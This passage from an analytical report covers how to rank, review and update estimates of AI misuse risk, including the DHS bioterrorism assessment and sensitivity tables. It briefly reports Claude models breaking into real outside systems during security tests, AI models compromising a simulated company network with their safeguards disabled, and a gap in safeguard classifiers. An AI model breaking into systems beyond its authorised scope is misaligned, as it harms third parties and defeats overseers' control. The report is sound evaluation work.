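Even the theorem's supporters cannot use it to rank misuse domains. If an engineered pandemic and an attack on nuclear command systems each had some chance of ending civilization, both would have infinite expected loss, as would every other domain with such a chance. Any safeguard that slightly reduced one of these risks would be worth an unlimited amount. The theorem is a good reason to examine how fast the tail falls, but an evaluator still needs a finite number to set priorities.

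### Caps, minimum shares and robust choices

One compromise is to cap the loss counted for any one event. A cap of $100 trillion reduces the $1,000 trillion scenario from $100 billion a year to $10 billion and leaves A and B unchanged. A cap of $10 trillion would cut B to $85 billion and put it behind A. No cap is obviously right, so the evaluator should rank the domains under at least two caps, applying each one to every domain.

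Ignoring scenarios below some probability works less well, because the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a scenario with a chance of 1 in 20,000 counts in full, but splitting it into ten equally likely versions, each with a chance of 1 in 200,000, removes it entirely.

Another compromise gives each domain a minimum share of the budget. If B and C each received 20% of the $1 billion and A the rest, and returns were constant, the spending would avert $4.1 billion a year instead of the $5 billion from funding A alone. The divided budget would avert $0.9 billion less, but it would protect against error and keep specialists working in each domain. If B's safeguard were five times as effective as expected, the divided budget would avert $5.7 billion. But minimum shares give whoever draws up the list of domains influence over the budget, because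 every domain listed is guaranteed money. A 5% minimum for each of the 24 risks in the Delphi survey would take 120% of the budget.

The evaluator can also look for a choice that does reasonably well under several models. The table shows how much harm, in billions of dollars a year, spending $1 billion averts under three models. The light model uses 0.4 million deaths per epidemic for B and a tail index of 2 for C; the heavy model uses 4.5 million deaths and a tail index of 1.1.

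| Safeguard for | Light tails | Central | Heavy tails | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 | 11 | 3 |
| One-third A, two-thirds C | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

C ranks last by expected harm in the first table, but its safeguard has the least bad worst case of any single choice. Splitting the money between A and C has an even better worst case. This method uses the same kind of information as rank probabilities but needs only the list of models, without a weight for each.

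The result can depend on which models are on that list. If the evaluator adds a fourth model in which the average epidemic kills 20 million people, the highest figure in the sources for B, then B's safeguard averts about $30 billion in losses and becomes the safest single choice. The evaluator should therefore include a model only if it is supported by evidence that could have counted against it, and should publish the result with and without the most extreme model.

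## Reviewing a ranking and knowing when to redo it

A wrong ranking of rare threats can go unnoticed for decades because the events that would expose it seldom happen. Reviewers therefore have to check the method and inputs. The US government's first ranking of bioterrorism threats shows how much such a check can find.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked biological agents by the harm terrorists might do with them. A presidential directive required an update every two years. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts with a group's decision to attack and branches at each later stage, such as the choice of agent, its production, a possible arrest and the release. Each branch had a probability. For each path, analysts multiplied the probabilities together and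 then by the estimated harm. They then added up the results for each agent.

DHS commissioned an independent review of the assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also found that the probability models were needlessly complicated, with far more detail than the data could support. The reviewers objected that too little of the work dealt with managing the risks it ranked, and that the tree did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, a fault that Brown and Cox later criticized in similar models.

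Detail is a problem because small errors multiply. If a path has 12 stages and each probability is 20% too high, the estimate for the whole path is about nine times too high. If the errors are in random directions, they partly cancel, and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about two. An error that affects every agent equally, such as a wrong figure for how often groups decide to attack, does not change the agents' order. Reviewers of a ranking should therefore look hardest at the stages where the agents differ.

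DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates. That wording let the department decide which recommendations qualified. An evaluator of AI misuse could make a firmer commitment by answering each objection with either a dated change or a reason for rejecting it.

### Why a quiet year says so little

Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance under the first estimate and a 99.9% chance under the second, so the likelihood ratio is

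0.99 / 0.999 = 0.991

After one year without a catastrophe, someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible would give the higher one a 49.8% chance of being right. If the true rate stayed constant, it would take about 330 such years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. One catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, and it would take about 250 quiet years to offset that evidence.

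### What an evaluator can test

The individual steps of an attack are easier to test than the whole attack, because researchers can repeat them in laboratories and on test networks. If a risk model gives one step a 50% chance of success and 10 of 50 trials succeed, the measured rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. The estimate for the whole attack should then fall by 60%, as long as the people in the trials resemble real attackers.

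Small events can also test an estimate of large ones. For example, suppose an estimate puts attacks that each cost more than $10 billion at 0.2 a year. If one power law holds from $100 million upwards, a tail index of 1.4 implies about 126 attacks a year above $100 million, while an index of 1.1 implies about 32. A complete count for a single year could distinguish between the two indices. If the count is 32 and other evidence supports an index of 1.4, attacks above $10 billion should happen about 0.05 times a year, a quarter of the original estimate. This test doesn't work for contagious diseases or self-spreading malware, because their largest events come from a different process than their smaller ones.

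Forecasters can also be scored on small events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, smaller AI harms, and losses from cybercrime. The catastrophe forecasts can't be scored soon, but the others will show within a few years which forecasters exaggerate, although accuracy about fraud may not carry over to pandemics.

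The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-aided cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. It also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. Recording the predictions beforehand stops analysts from deciding after an attack that they had expected it.

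But predictions about how an attack will happen can't be fully scored until one does, and they don't show how likely an attack is in a given year. Even a good score would be weak evidence, because if nine independent predictions each had an even chance of coming true, at least seven would come true 9% of the time by luck. All nine concern the same attack, so several could easily be right or wrong together.

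Forecasts with dates can help test rival views without waiting for a major attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses. Someone who disagrees could forecast how many terrorism convictions by the end of 2028 will be for cases in which AI helped with a weapon, and both sides could then check that number against court records.

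Near misses are also evidence, if somebody finds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These were accidents, not misuse, but they show how a count depends on the search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August, in transcripts the first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe. An evaluator using the first count would have underestimated the rate by a quarter.

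### Changing one input at a time

In an audit, the evaluator tests which uncertain inputs decide the order by changing the tail index, the detection rates and the expert weights one at a time and recording every change that reorders the list. Three invented domains illustrate the procedure.

- **Fraud:** victims report $2 billion of losses a year, and the evaluator thinks this is 10% of the total.
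- **Infrastructure attack:** there are 0.5 attacks a year, with a minimum loss of $10 billion and a tail index of 1.5.
- **Biological attack:** one attack would cost $8 trillion. Two experts put its annual chance at 0.02% and 0.2%, and the evaluator weights them equally.

The table gives expected annual harm in billions of dollars.

| Change | Fraud | Infrastructure | Biological | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
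| None | 20 | 15 | 8.8 | Fraud |
| Tail index 1.2 | 20 | 30 | 8.8 | Infrastructure |
| Tail index 1.8 | 20 | 11.3 | 8.8 | Fraud |
| 5% of fraud reported | 40 | 15 | 8.8 | Fraud |
| 20% of fraud reported | 10 | 15 | 8.8 | Infrastructure |
| 80% weight on the more worried expert | 20 | 15 | 13.1 | Fraud |
| 80% weight on the less worried expert | 20 | 15 | 4.5 | Fraud |

The evaluator should also work out the input values at which the order changes. Infrastructure overtakes fraud when the tail index falls below 1.33 or when victims report more than 13% of fraud losses. If the index of 1.5 comes from 50 events, its standard error is about 0.2, so 1.33 is less than one standard error away and first place is unsettled. Biological attack overtakes infrastructure only if the more worried expert gets over 93% of the weight. More fraud surveys or a better loss record would therefore improve this ranking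 more than another round of expert interviews.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that alter the ranking. Biological attack stays third if the evaluator only sets the tail index to 1.8 or only gives the more worried expert 80% of the weight, but it moves up to second if both change. Three values for each of three inputs give only 27 combinations, so the evaluator can run them all. Fraud ranks first in 15, infrastructure in 11 and biological attack in one. These counts are not probabilities, because some combinations are much more plausible than others. The optimiser's curse, which makes the top item likely to be overestimated, is another reason to check that item's inputs first.

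### A second team with its own list

Changing the inputs will not reveal an event that the evaluator left out, and Carpenter and colleagues consider such gaps the central limitation of current risk analysis. A second team should therefore build its own event set before it sees the first team's list or numbers.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of event both teams missed. If one team lists 40 kinds, the other lists 30 and 20 appear on both, the teams have found 50 between them. The overlap method used to count criminal groups estimates a total of 60, so about ten are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, since analysts who read the same reports tend to overlook the same events. Recruiting the second team from another profession, such as insurance or hospital management, would make the lists more independent.

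The teams should then compare rates and losses for the events they both included. If they agree on a loss of $50 billion but one team puts the rate at 1% a year and the other at 5%, they need to find out why their rates differ, because further work on the loss won't settle the ranking.

### How fast the inputs expire

AI models first completed the 32-step attack in April 2026, on a small, weakly defended test network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, warned at the time that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI also expected undefended networks to become too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

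By December, two OpenAI models had taken control of a much harder simulated company network, AISI's hardest, in every completed run and without human help (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

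The test conditions limit what an evaluator can infer. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several that helped the models:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
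- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. On the other hand, AISI gave the models only an objective, and it thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

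Defensive tools, which were missing in April, were therefore present in December, but active defenders were still missing. An evaluator should set the chance of a successful attack on a real company above zero and well below 100%. If safeguards stopped 90% of attackers and defenders stopped 80% of the remaining attacks, 2% would succeed. The 90% and 80% figures are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate each separately.

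Results from Irregular, a security company, show why one test is not enough. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges but never beat AISI's network. The two tests measure different abilities, so an evaluator who used only one could estimate either model's chance of success as zero or far above zero.

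Estimates of safeguards go out of date too. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen nearly fivefold. Repeated attempts offset much of this improvement. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get through 59% of the time with Astra and more than 99% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, an evaluator who updated estimates of the models' abilities but not of their safeguards would overstate the added harm.

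A model's safeguards matter less once an open-weight model has the same abilities. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that the gap had narrowed. If the lag were six months, attackers could privately run a model with December 2026's abilities by June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made in 2026, so June is a date for reviewing the ranking again.

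### Outside review and what the reviewer can see

An outside reviewer can catch errors that the evaluator's own staff miss, but only in the evidence the reviewer sees. In October, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk to be low, but they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

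In November, METR reported on a different section with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers still could not check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

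A review of a misuse ranking would face the same limits, although neither section concerns misuse. Anthropic could reasonably withhold details that would help attackers, and readers would then have to trust the reviewer. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer can do the same for each domain, so readers know which positions in the ranking depend on evidence they can't see.

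Reviewers also need claims they can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, "biological risk is low" is hard to audit, so a company could instead write, "The annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people is 0.5%, and we would double that estimate if novices with AI finished this task twice as often." A reviewer could then dispute the rate and run the experiment.

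### Triggers for a new ranking

An evaluator who reviewed the ranking yearly, starting in April 2026, would have kept using that month's cyber results until the following spring. The evaluator should therefore set a date for a full review and list the events that will prompt an earlier one, along with the inputs to re-estimate after each event.

| Trigger | Inputs to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| A model passes a test that the ranking assumed no model could pass | Chance of success |
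| An open-weight model gains an ability previously found only in hosted models | Share of attackers whom safeguards can stop |
| A developer finds a gap in its safeguards | Chance of success, and past counts of blocked requests |
| A new trial or survey moves an input past the value at which the order changes | That input |
| Two losses that should each occur once in 20 years happen within three years | Rate and tail index |
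| Scored forecasts show that an expert's ranges are much too narrow | Expert weights |

The two large losses would be strong evidence against the ranking's rate, since they would have about a 1% chance of occurring if it were right. A gap in safeguards can require corrections to earlier years. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Any count of blocked requests from those months would have been too low.

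Critics can fairly object that frequent revision will make priorities follow the news. One frightening demonstration would move specialists to a new top item, and another would move them again a few months later. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many expected AI threats are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. It adds that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology to sophisticated inventions.

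Naming the inputs in advance partly answers this objection. The AISI result is evidence about an attack's chance of success, but it does not show that more people want to attack, so the estimated number of attackers should not change. A news story that changes no input should not change the ranking. The Center's point about cheap technology is a reason to be cautious about the number of attempts, though at $168 a run the price alone would deter few criminals.

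The evaluator can also require a clear lead before moving money. Suppose two domains each cause $50 billion of harm a year, and each monthly estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $10 billion. The top-ranked domain would then change about every other month because of error alone. If a domain had to lead by $25 billion to replace the current leader, a false change would happen about once in two years. But the rule would also delay justified changes. If the other domain's true harm rose to $75 billion a year, the evaluator would take two months on average to act on it.

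Recalculating a ranking takes little work and moving staff and safeguards takes much more, so the required lead should apply only to moving them. It should not apply to irreversible decisions. Before publishing a model's weights, for example, a developer should use the newest estimates even if the order changed the day before.
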